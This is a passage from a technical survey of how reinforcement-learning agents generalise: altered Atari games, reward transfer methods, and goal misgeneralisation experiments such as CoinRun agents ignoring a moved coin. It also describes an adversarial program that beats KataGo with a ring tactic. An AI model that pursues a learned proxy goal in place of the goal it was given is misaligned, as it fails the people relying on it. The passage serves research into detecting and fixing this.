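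The altered versions of the two games on which people got worse are not clearly easier than the originals. In *Bank Heist*, the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player, in return for larger rewards. The human score fell by about 5% after subtracting the score from random play, and every algorithm that learns from the screen scored zero. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, people had to navigate a different maze, and their score fell by 37%, compared with 87% for IMPALA. The researchers suggest that people may have become tired or relied on a safe route that the new maze did not have. Relying on such a route would be much the same mistake as the agents made.

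### When the source of points disappears

The zeros in *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* may have a different cause from the failure in *Pong*. Punching monkeys earns points in *Kangaroo*, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of rescuing the joey. With the monkeys removed, the agent can no longer earn points by fighting, and it does not climb to the joey, which its training never required.

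In *Seaquest*, the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. In a version without enemies, the player can no longer score by shooting and has to bring divers to the surface. In a version of *River Raid* with restricted firing, the player can shoot only at obstacles it cannot avoid, which also removes a way of scoring that the agents had practised.

These agents may have read the screen correctly and learned an effective way to earn their reward that the altered game no longer offers. People could take advantage of the easier game because they knew, or quickly worked out, other ways to score. These results are good evidence that the agents learned less of the game than their scores suggest, but weaker evidence of a visual shortcut than the *Pong* and *Breakout* results. Experiments that deliberately change the intended goal can distinguish what an agent can do from what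 it pursues.

### Why IMPALA did better

IMPALA was the main exception to this pattern. On average, it stayed above the level of a professional games tester on the altered games, so learning from screens does not always lead to fragile policies.

The average leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, a common way to limit the effect of extreme scores. This reduces the effect of IMPALA's scores of zero on the altered versions of *Bank Heist*, *Frostbite*, *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*. The professional's scores also come from the normal games. Beginners scored higher on the easier versions, and a professional probably would too, so the human benchmark for those versions is probably too low.

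Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA benefits from V-trace, from collecting experience with many actors, and from smoother changes to its policy. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of these three factors. IMPALA also has a more elaborate network than DQN. According to the main text, no other algorithm has such a network, but the appendix lists a similar one for PPO, so it is unclear whether the network could explain IMPALA's advantage over PPO. Testing this would require training the same network with each algorithm.

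### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

For some agents, a separate program finds objects such as the ball, paddles and enemies, and passes on their outlines or positions. These agents do not have to learn what counts as an object, and they never see colours or the background. They still learn how to act by trial and error.

With such input, colour changes had little effect. An agent that saw only outlines scored 259 on normal *Breakout* and 256 with the ball and paddle recoloured. In *River Raid*, the colour change that left PPO with 368 points reduced this agent's score only from 7,958 to 7,850. The researchers produced this robustness by removing colour from the input; the agent did not learn it.

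The same agent also did much better than ordinary PPO against the lazy *Pong* opponent, scoring 12 points to PPO's −15. The outlines also show the opponent's paddle, so the shortcut was still available. Simpler input may make it easier for an agent to learn to follow the ball, but Blüml and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. Removing the monkeys from *Kangaroo* cut the outline agent's score from 8,425 to zero. SCoBots, which also receive objects and choose their actions with decision trees (series of yes-or-no tests), had the smallest average drop. Their average score relative to the professional's fell by 20% over the full set of altered games, and they lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study.

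These agents need someone to define the relevant objects for each game, so they lose some of the generality that made DQN attractive. The agents that saw outlines also trained on only 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the others, which makes their lower scores on some normal games hard to interpret. The results support the idea that better input removes some shortcuts, particularly visual ones, but not that it is enough for an agent to adapt to new rules or scoring.

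### JAXtari's modified games

JAXtari, the collection of fast Atari remakes, allows a wider range of alterations because researchers can edit the games' code directly. In *Kangaroo*, they can move the ladders, replace them with ropes, or start the player on a higher floor. In *Breakout*, they can add gravity or make the ball drift to one side. They can change a rule before the game starts or adjust the game's state after every step, and they can combine several changes.

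Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified versions, using the same measure of change as in the HackAtari tests. Scores fell under most modifications and rarely rose. In several games, replacing the images of objects was enough to make agents that learn from the screen fail, though the gameplay stayed the same. These results usefully confirm the HackAtari findings because the team trained new agents on rebuilt games, but the two projects share several researchers and much of their method, so this is not a fully independent replication.

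The overall result also combines very different kinds of change. Some modifications make a game easier, such as a larger paddle in *Breakout*, while others make it harder, such as a 4-pixel paddle or a ship in *Gravitar* that uses fuel five times as fast. Some change the reward, for example by penalising the player for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that not every modification is a meaningful test and recommend reporting the different types separately. A low score with a tiny paddle may only reflect the added difficulty, which is a much less plausible explanation for a low score when ropes replace ladders.

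These agents always took the action with the highest probability, which may have contributed to the drops. In Keshari's tests, the same setting sharply reduced a PPO agent's return on new levels of Miner. Repeating the test with agents that choose randomly among the likely actions would show how much of the drop remains.

### Unfamiliar opponents in Go

An opponent's style of play is also part of the environment, and it can change while the rules, board and goal stay the same. Programs that train by playing themselves mostly face opponents that play as they do. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, learned this way.

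Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, although it does not play Go well by normal standards. Its most successful method is to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around some of the attacking program's stones, then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large part of the board. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

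KataGo was vulnerable even though it uses the rules of the game to search many moves ahead, like the planners that do well on new Mario levels. The search has to stop somewhere, and KataGo relies on its neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will not favor moves that defend it.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training it on positions that people had constructed to include the attack, training attackers and defenders in turn over several rounds, and replacing its type of network with a different one. The defended programs became better at resisting attacks they had practised against, but newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the reliable new attacks were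 variations on the same ring.

These win rates are not comparable to the results on altered Atari games, because the attacker played a very large number of games against its victim to find a weakness, whereas nobody optimised the HackAtari variations to defeat a particular agent. An ordinary opponent would be unlikely to find the ring by accident, and KataGo remains far stronger than people in normal play. But the Go results show that superhuman strength, self-play and search are not enough to make a program reliable against every opponent.

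### Are zero-shot tests fair?

An agent that has seen the ball in only one colour cannot know that colour is irrelevant. In another game, colour might distinguish a ball to catch from a bomb to avoid. Both interpretations fit the agent's experience equally well, and its reward does not favour the one a person would choose. From this point of view, a failure after a change of colour shows only that the training was incomplete.

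People already have the missing information from years of experience. They know that a ball is still a ball when its colour changes, and they expect an empty road to be safe to cross. Blüml and colleagues regard this as the point of the comparison. They argue that agents need similar prior assumptions, and that high scores on the normal game had led people to overestimate the agents' understanding. The tests fairly measure what a particular trained agent can do, which matters to anyone who wants to use it, but not what reinforcement learning could achieve with more varied training.

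Giving the agents time to adapt would make the comparison with people fairer, but 15 minutes of play at normal speed is only 13,500 steps at four frames per step. The PPO agents in the HackAtari study updated their network every 1,280 steps, so they would complete about ten updates in that time. They would probably not recover much of their performance, and the test would measure how slowly they learn instead of how they respond to surprise.

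The other remedy is to vary the game during training. Delfosse and colleagues point out that JAXtari could change colours, objects and physics at random while an agent trains, almost without slowing training. They tested only agents trained on unmodified games, so they did not measure how much this would help. In CoinRun, training on more varied levels nearly eliminated the performance gap between training levels and new ones, and training with varied colours might do the same for the gap caused by colour changes.

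Training on one kind of variation may not protect an agent from other kinds. The defended versions of KataGo had practised against many forms of the ring attack and still lost to new ones. Blüml and colleagues expect a similar risk as the HackAtari collection becomes popular, because researchers may produce agents that handle its variations and little else. They suggest reserving some variations for testing, as others do with levels.

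## Why a trained policy is tied to its reward

The agents that failed in *Kangaroo* without its monkeys had lost a source of points, but the scoring rules had stayed the same. Changing the scoring rules causes a more basic problem, because training adds all the rewards together and the trained agent keeps only the result, so nobody can replace the old reward with a new one.

### The reward inside the value function

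The value of taking action a in situation s is the average return that follows:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

E stands for the average over everything that may happen if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) starts from this formula because it combines the dynamics (what happens after each action) with the reward (what each event is worth), and the two can change separately.

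At every step, Q-learning adds the latest reward to the highest estimate for the next situation. A finished table therefore holds only totals. An entry of 30 may come from a distant flag or from a row of nearby coins, and the table does not record which. If a designer doubles the value of a coin, the new entry could be anything from 30 to 60.

A PPO agent keeps even less. It needs only its action probabilities to play, and the old reward has shaped every one of them.

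### A fork in the level

Suppose Mario reaches a fork near the end of a level and cannot turn back once he picks a path. The lower path leads to the flag in 10 steps, and he stomps an enemy in his way on the fifth. The upper path takes 20 steps, and he picks up coins on the third, fifth and seventh. The table gives the value of each choice with a discount factor of 0.99, under a "finish" reward of 10 points for the flag and a "coins" reward of 1 point per coin.

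| Reward | Lower path | Upper path |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 × 0.99⁹ = 9.14 | 10 × 0.99¹⁹ = 8.26 |
| Coins | 0 | 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁶ = 2.88 |

The best choice is the lower path under the first reward and the upper path under the second. An agent trained to finish would take the lower path under either reward and collect no coins. Its stored values for both paths are wrong under the second reward, and so is the order in which they rank the paths.

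Some changes to the reward don't affect which path is best. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every value and keeps the values in the same order. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses a more general version of this rule, which also allows adding the same constant to every reward. Adding a constant keeps the order when a task goes on forever, but a Mario level ends at the flag. An extra point per step would raise the value of the lower path to 18.70 and that of the upper path to 26.47, so the agent would do better to take the longer upper path.

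### No input for a new goal

If the screen looks the same in the finish game and the coins game, an ordinary policy network computes the same action probabilities in both. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes an alternative policy that also takes the current goal as input. The goal stays fixed for the whole episode.

Without that input, a policy trained on both rewards cannot be best for each, however long it trains. At the fork, a policy that takes either path half the time averages 8.70 points under the finish reward and 1.44 under the coins reward. Taking the better path for each reward would earn 9.14 and 2.88.

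An agent with a memory could work out the goal during play if it observed its rewards, but standard DQN and PPO networks receive only the screen.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

An agent may also pursue the wrong goal when the reward has not changed. If the flag is at the far right of every training level, like the coin in CoinRun, an agent that looks for the flag earns the same reward as one that simply goes right. Training is then underspecified, meaning that the rewards fit more than one rule and cannot favour the one the designer intended.

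Probability theory gives a precise version of this. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, treat the training levels as evidence D about the environment, including its rewards, and consider every environment that fits the evidence. Let F be the hypothesis that the flag earns the points and R the hypothesis that the right-hand end does. Both predict exactly the same training rewards, so the evidence leaves their relative probability where it was:

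P(F | D) / P(R | D) = P(F) / P(R)

This is true whether the agent trains on a hundred levels or a hundred thousand, as long as the flag is always in the same place. Training on more of these levels therefore helps the agent handle new layouts but doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Levels with the flag elsewhere do help, but a few of them give the agent only a weak incentive to seek the flag itself. If one level in a hundred has the flag elsewhere, an agent that always goes right still wins up to 99% of the time.

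Which rule the agent learns then depends on the network, the training method and chance. Going right may well be easier to learn, since the agent does not have to recognise a flag.

### Uncertainty as hidden information

Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent with limited training should act differently from one that has seen every level. Their example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can find them by looking through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map. In the zoos where it trained, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if using the map works less than 95% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

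The map contains all the information the robot needs. But the robot cannot extract it reliably, so the otters' location is as good as hidden. Researchers call a task with hidden information a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call their version an epistemic POMDP, because what hides the information is the agent's own lack of knowledge. In this model, each episode begins by drawing one environment M at random from all those that fit the training evidence, weighted by how probable they are. The agent does not observe which one it got. The expected score of a policy π in testing is its average over these environments:

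J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

The formula also applies to the fork. Suppose the agent's training leaves the finish reward and the coins reward equally likely to apply. The lower path is then worth 0.5 × 9.14 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.57, and the upper path is worth 0.5 × 8.26 + 0.5 × 2.88 = 5.57. The upper path is the better choice, even though it is not the quickest way to the flag.

The researchers tested the idea with a game in which an agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A DQN agent learned to label the training pictures, but when it was wrong about a new one, it repeated the same answer at every step. Two modified agents did better on new pictures, one by guessing at random after a mistake and the other by working through the remaining labels. All three performed equally well on the training pictures,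 so DQN would not have earned more reward in training by learning either method.

Suppose the agent gives one label a 70% chance of being correct and another 30%. If it always repeats its first guess, there is a 30% chance that it loses a point at every step forever, for a total of 100 points at a discount factor of 0.99. Its expected loss is therefore 30 points. If it tried the second label after a mistake, its expected loss would be only 0.3 points.

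This account also fits Keshari's Miner agent, which did much better on new levels when it chose its actions partly at random. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same kind of randomness in every situation can also fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each one.

The LEEP method trains several PPO policies on overlapping selections of the training levels and penalises each one for differing from a combined policy. To form the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any policy gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy chooses left with 90% probability and another chooses right with 90%, the combined policy chooses each half the time. If both choose left with 90%, so does the combined policy. The combined policy therefore acts more randomly where the individual policies have learned different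 things.

With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was lower than before training began, and LEEP avoided this drop. The researchers acknowledge that four policies are a crude substitute for all the environments that fit the evidence. All four policies also train with the same reward on levels from the same source. If the flag is always at the far right, they may all learn to go right, and their agreement would hide the ambiguity between going right and reaching the flag.

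### Goal-conditioned value functions

The most direct remedy for the missing input is to add one. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, train a single network to estimate values for many goals. It receives a goal g along with the situation, and each goal has its own reward r_g. In the notation used earlier, the learning rule becomes

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α [ r_g + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g) ]

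One step of play can train the agent on every goal. If Mario lands on a tile, the program can reward that step under the goal "reach this tile" and not under the others, whichever goal he was pursuing. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, researchers made each pellet a goal, identified by its screen coordinates. Nearby pellets have similar coordinates and call for similar moves, so the network can estimate values for pellets it never trained on.

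Once the agent has practised enough combinations of situations and goals, it can pursue a new goal of a familiar kind without further learning. In one small grid world, it needed about a quarter of the combinations. Goals in unfamiliar places are harder. A network trained on goals in three rooms of a maze reached only 24% of the best possible performance on goals in the fourth, on a scale where random play scores zero. Schaul and colleagues found that training could become unstable when the network learned from its own estimates while generalising over goals.

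An agent is also limited by the range of goals it was trained on. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that an agent trained to reach any single place cannot automatically go to the nearer of two places, or avoid certain places on the way. In Mario, such an agent could not automatically collect as many coins as possible either, since that goal is not a single place. Another program could direct the agent from coin to coin, but that program would have to decide which coins are worth the time, which is much of the task.

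### Successor features

Another approach stores predictions of what will happen separately from how much reward it brings. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation, which describes a situation by the situations likely to follow it. Barreto and colleagues generalised this to successor features, which predict chosen quantities such as coins.

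Let φ be a list of features that records the relevant events in each step, and let w be a list of weights that gives the worth of each event. If the reward is the weighted sum φ·w, the weights can be taken out of the average:

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ] = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The successor features ψ are the discounted amounts of each event that the agent can expect under its current policy. The agent can learn them by almost any method that learns values, because each feature plays the part of a reward:

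ψ(s, a) = φ₁ + γE[ ψ(s′, a′) ]

At the fork, the features are progress, coins and kills. The last checkpoint is at the flag, so progress is 1 on the step that reaches it and 0 before that. The lower path has ψ = (0.914, 0, 0.961), and the upper path has ψ = (0.826, 2.882, 0). The table shows these numbers multiplied by four sets of weights.

| Weights for progress, coins and kills | Lower path | Upper path | Better choice |
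|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 9.14 | 8.26 | lower |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2.88 | upper |
| 10, 1, 0 | 9.14 | 11.14 | upper |
| 10, 1, 3 | 12.02 | 11.14 | lower |

The agent can evaluate all four rewards without playing another step. If it stored only Q, as the runner, collector and killer agents in the Mario study did, it would need separate training for each one.

If the agent isn't given the new weights, it has to estimate them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes doing this with linear regression, which finds the weights that best match the rewards observed in a few situations. One step with a coin, one with a kill and one at the flag would be enough to find the three weights. If the sample contains no kills, the weight for kills remains unknown.

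The fork is an easy case because Mario has nothing left to decide after choosing a path. Usually, ψ depends on what the agent does later. Suppose a hidden block on the lower path holds five coins, and the old policy always runs past it. The successor features for the lower path then include no coins, however large the new reward for collecting them is.

Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several old policies. At each step, the agent evaluates all of them under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They call this generalised policy improvement. The agent can follow a runner's policy in one place and a collector's in another, and so do better than either. The combined policy is never worse than the best old one if the values are exact. If they are off by at most ε, it is worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is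 200ε at a discount factor γ of 0.99. The guarantee covers only the stored policies, so if none of them hits the hidden block, the agent has no estimate that includes its coins.

A second result compares the combined policy with the best possible one. The shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max · d + ε )

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list in any step, and d is the distance between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent has learned the best policy. This supports the intuition that an agent should do well on a task that resembles an old one. As a numerical guarantee, it can be very weak. If the agent has trained with weights (10, 0, 0) and the new weights are (10, 1, 0), then d is 1. In the fork example φ_max is also 1, so even with perfect estimates the formula allows a shortfall of 200 points. The best path is worth only about 11.

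The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. A reward for mushrooms or a bonus for collecting all the coins does not fit the three features used here unless someone adds a feature for it. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some guarantees are possible even for rewards that do not fit, although no choice of weights can recover information that the features leave out.

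This assumes the rest of the game stays the same. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, who study how people learn from rewards, place the successor representation between stored action values and planning from scratch. It adapts more easily than stored values, but because it relies on stored predictions, it is insensitive to some changes in a task. For example, if a new wall blocks the upper path, the agent's successor features still include the three coins until it learns otherwise.

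### Forward-backward representations

With successor features, someone has to choose the features and the tasks used to build the library. Forward-backward representations, introduced by Touati and Ollivier, are meant to avoid both choices. The agent explores the game without any reward, and someone specifies what it should do only afterwards.

The method starts from the successor measure M, which gives the expected discounted number of times the agent will later take each action in each situation. The value of an action is then a sum over all of them:

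Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′, a′) · r(s′, a′)

M contains no reward, so it stays valid when the reward changes. But it applies to only one policy, and it is very large. The simplest Mario level has up to 20,776 situations and three actions, or up to 62,328 situation-action pairs. M has an entry for every combination of two pairs, up to about 3.9 billion. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the ideal version, in which the agent has M for a set of policies and picks the policy with the highest value under the new reward. This works for every reward only if the set contains the best policy for each one.

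Touati and Ollivier compress M into two lists of d numbers. The forward list F(s, a, z) describes where the agent is likely to go from a situation, and the backward list B(s′, a′) describes how it can get to one. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products approximates the corresponding entry of M, after correcting for how often each pair (s′, a′) occurs in the training data. The input z, also a list of d numbers, determines which policy the agent follows.

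Once the reward is known, the agent needs three steps:

1. It averages r(s, a) · B(s, a) over situations from its training data. The result is the list z for this reward.
2. It estimates the value of each action as F(s, a, z)·z.
3. It takes the action with the highest value.

The first step puts the reward into the sum for Q in advance, so the agent doesn't have to go through all the pairs at every move. If F and B are exact, the policy is optimal for any reward. The user can also combine goals, for example by adding the backward lists of places to visit and subtracting those of places to avoid.

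The method does not ensure that the agent explores well during the first phase. If the agent never finds the hidden block, it will not have learned how to reach it. The state must also contain everything the reward depends on. If the agent observes only Mario's position, it cannot tell a coin from the empty space the coin leaves behind, and the best policy for a coin reward could be to stand still where the coin used to be.

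Compression causes further errors. Touati and Ollivier expect a short list to preserve large-scale patterns and blur local detail. With a short list, their maze agent often stopped right next to its goal. They prove that if the forward-backward product has an average error of ε, the policy's shortfall is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With an error ε of 0.01, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a largest reward of 10 points for the flag, the bound allows a shortfall of 30 points, three times the flag's value.

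Zheng and colleagues are more sceptical. They prove that an exact list needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs of situation and action, or up to 62,328 for the simplest Mario level. With a shorter list, the value estimates for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. This does not contradict Touati and Ollivier's limit, which grows with the size of the reward. But the rewards people care about may be easier than the worst case. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 numbers were enough for moving around in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

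Training is also circular, because F determines the agent's policy for each z, and that policy determines what F should predict. Each update to F changes the target for the next. The usual proof that repeated updates settle on the right values does not apply, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the method converges in practice. Their variant learns the lists for one fixed policy, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. This makes training more stable, but a single improvement does not generally produce the best policy.

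### Learned world models

The agent can also learn a model that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, then use it to plan. At the fork, it would simulate both paths and add up the rewards along each. Changing the goal only requires replacing the formula that scores the simulated events. Baumgarten's A* program could be changed to collect coins in the same way, although it would also need a new estimate of which unfinished paths look promising.

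Planning for each new reward takes time, as Touati and Ollivier point out, and accurate predictions over long periods have proved difficult. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of the upper path right 82% of the time, but all 190 steps of a full run only 15% of the time. Planning again every few moves helps because the agent starts from its real situation each time, but it still has to judge distant coins or pits.

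Many planners avoid long simulations by stopping early and using a value function to estimate the rest. That value function was learned from the old reward, so these planners still depend on it. MuZero's model also depends on the reward, because it is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves instead of future screens, and it may leave out anything that did not matter for the old score. A model that predicts the full situation is easier to reuse, but it has to learn much more, and it is reliable only in parts of the game that the agent has explored.

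### When the goal's name is ambiguous

All four remedies provide a way to include the new goal in the calculation, but an agent can still learn the wrong meaning for it. Suppose a goal-conditioned agent trains with the instruction "flag" on levels where the flag is always at the far right. Going to the right-hand end always satisfies the instruction, so the agent may learn that "flag" means "go to the right-hand end".

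The same can happen when a network learns the features or the reward formula from screen images. A feature meant to detect the flag may respond to the castle behind it, and a planner would then head for the castle. Reading the flag's position from the game's memory makes the reward unambiguous, but a policy that sees only the screen can still confuse the flag with the castle. To separate them, the designer has to notice the ambiguity and include levels where the flag is not at the far right.

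## Experiments in which the goal changes

To tell whether a CoinRun agent has learned to get the coin or just to go right, researchers have to move the coin. If the agent still runs and jumps well but ignores the coin, it has kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Other experiments change the task and then continue training to see how much of the old skill is still useful.

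### The moved coin in CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in a random place that the character could reach and tested the agents without further training. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still clearing obstacles and dodging enemies on the way.

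An agent can reach the coin without pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that moves right and jumps at random, without any input from the screen. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points probably comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Without the script for comparison, the agent's success rate could have been mistaken for evidence that it had partly learned to pursue the coin. In one recording, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

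Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the agents may have had a weak tendency to pursue the coin.

When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin much more often, and randomizing more of the levels helped further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) estimated from the researchers' chart that goal failures fell by a factor of three. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in just the rightmost 20% of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

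### Wrong goal or lost skill

An agent that pursues the wrong goal can earn the same low score as one that has lost its skill. In a slide presentation, Langosco and colleagues show a loss of skill by changing the contrast of the CoinRun screen, which stops the agent from playing competently. To tell the two failures apart in their experiments, they counted how often an agent died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Only the latter counts as goal misgeneralisation.

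They also propose a formal test of whether a player moving through a level was heading for some place or following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. The test calculates how probable the player's path is under each explanation. On a 20 by 20 grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed player had produced paths leading straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wander at random until they meet a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths by rule, so the result supports their definition but does not measure a trained agent. The calculation also becomes impractical in large games.

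PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and in CoinRun the two learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues collected the value estimates for 950 screens. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so the policy had apparently learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. A correct value function would therefore not guarantee that the policy pursues the correct goal.

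An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent suggested that its value function responded to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the response mostly disappeared. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier analysis, pointed out that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun, so the test levels differed from its training levels in more than the coin's position.

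### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner during training did not fully solve the problem. The agent relied on location until the area was quite large, so the 2% and 20% figures from CoinRun do not apply generally.

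Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. Later studies show that the preference for colour is not general. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and that the preference could change when only the random seed of the training run changed.

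In a third game, the agent earns a reward for opening chests and needs one key for each. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key makes sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

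### Asking for help

One proposed remedy is to let the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that had only seen coins at the end of levels. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent's action probabilities showed enough uncertainty, it asked the expert for the next move.

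Help from the expert improved the results, but it usually came too late. The agent rarely asked for help when it passed the coin and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after finding no coin there. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The program given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal description of the screen, taken from a late layer of its network. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the internal description probably leaves out the coin. If so,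 no method that relies on this description can detect that the coin has moved.

### Finding the informative levels

An agent can learn the right goal only if some training levels reward it for doing so, and a designer may not know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to find them automatically. Their measure is regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return that the agent gets:

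regret = best possible return − agent's return

A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is usually in the upper left corner may learn to always run there. If reaching the cheese earns 1 point, the mouse's regret (the best possible score minus its own) is 0 when the cheese is in that corner and 1 when it is elsewhere. If mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare, they lower the mouse's average score so little that standard training may never correct its behaviour. A program that selects levels with high regret would keep presenting the mazes that the mouse fails.

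Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training reduces an agent's worst average regret to ε, its return is at most ε below optimal on any mix of the available levels. Standard training has no such guarantee when informative levels are rare. In two of their three grid games, agents trained the standard way learned the right goal only when about 10% of the levels were informative, and in the third about 1% was enough.

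The regret-based methods usually needed fewer of these levels. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded when such levels made up 1% of the total. ACCEL, the most flexible of them, also makes small changes to existing levels. When the researchers gave it the exact highest possible return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

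Few video games allow an exact calculation of the best return, so a practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. This worked badly in the game with keys and chests, because when an agent rarely does well on an informative level, the estimate of its regret there is too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training. The method also needs a source of levels that can produce the informative ones, and a reward that is correct in them. The results come from small mazes that the agents receive as grids of yes-or-no values, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the screens of a commercial game.

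A different approach is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree to choose actions. In a small grid world with lava, one could see from the tree alone that the agent had not learned the task properly, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Training on randomised layouts fixed the problem. A tree for a full video game could be too large to check this way.

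### Old goals after retraining

A designer who notices that an agent has learned the wrong goal can retrain it on the right one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests whether the old goal then disappears. The agents move through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

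Afterwards, the agents had to choose between two objects in the same maze. The researchers tested every pair of 24 objects, or 276 pairs, with 100 attempts per pair. They then gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When object A scores one point higher than the other object, the agent chooses A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though their training had never required them to choose between objects.

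The agents kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal lacked. The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so an agent lost nothing by remaining attracted to the old one, which may be one reason the preferences persisted.

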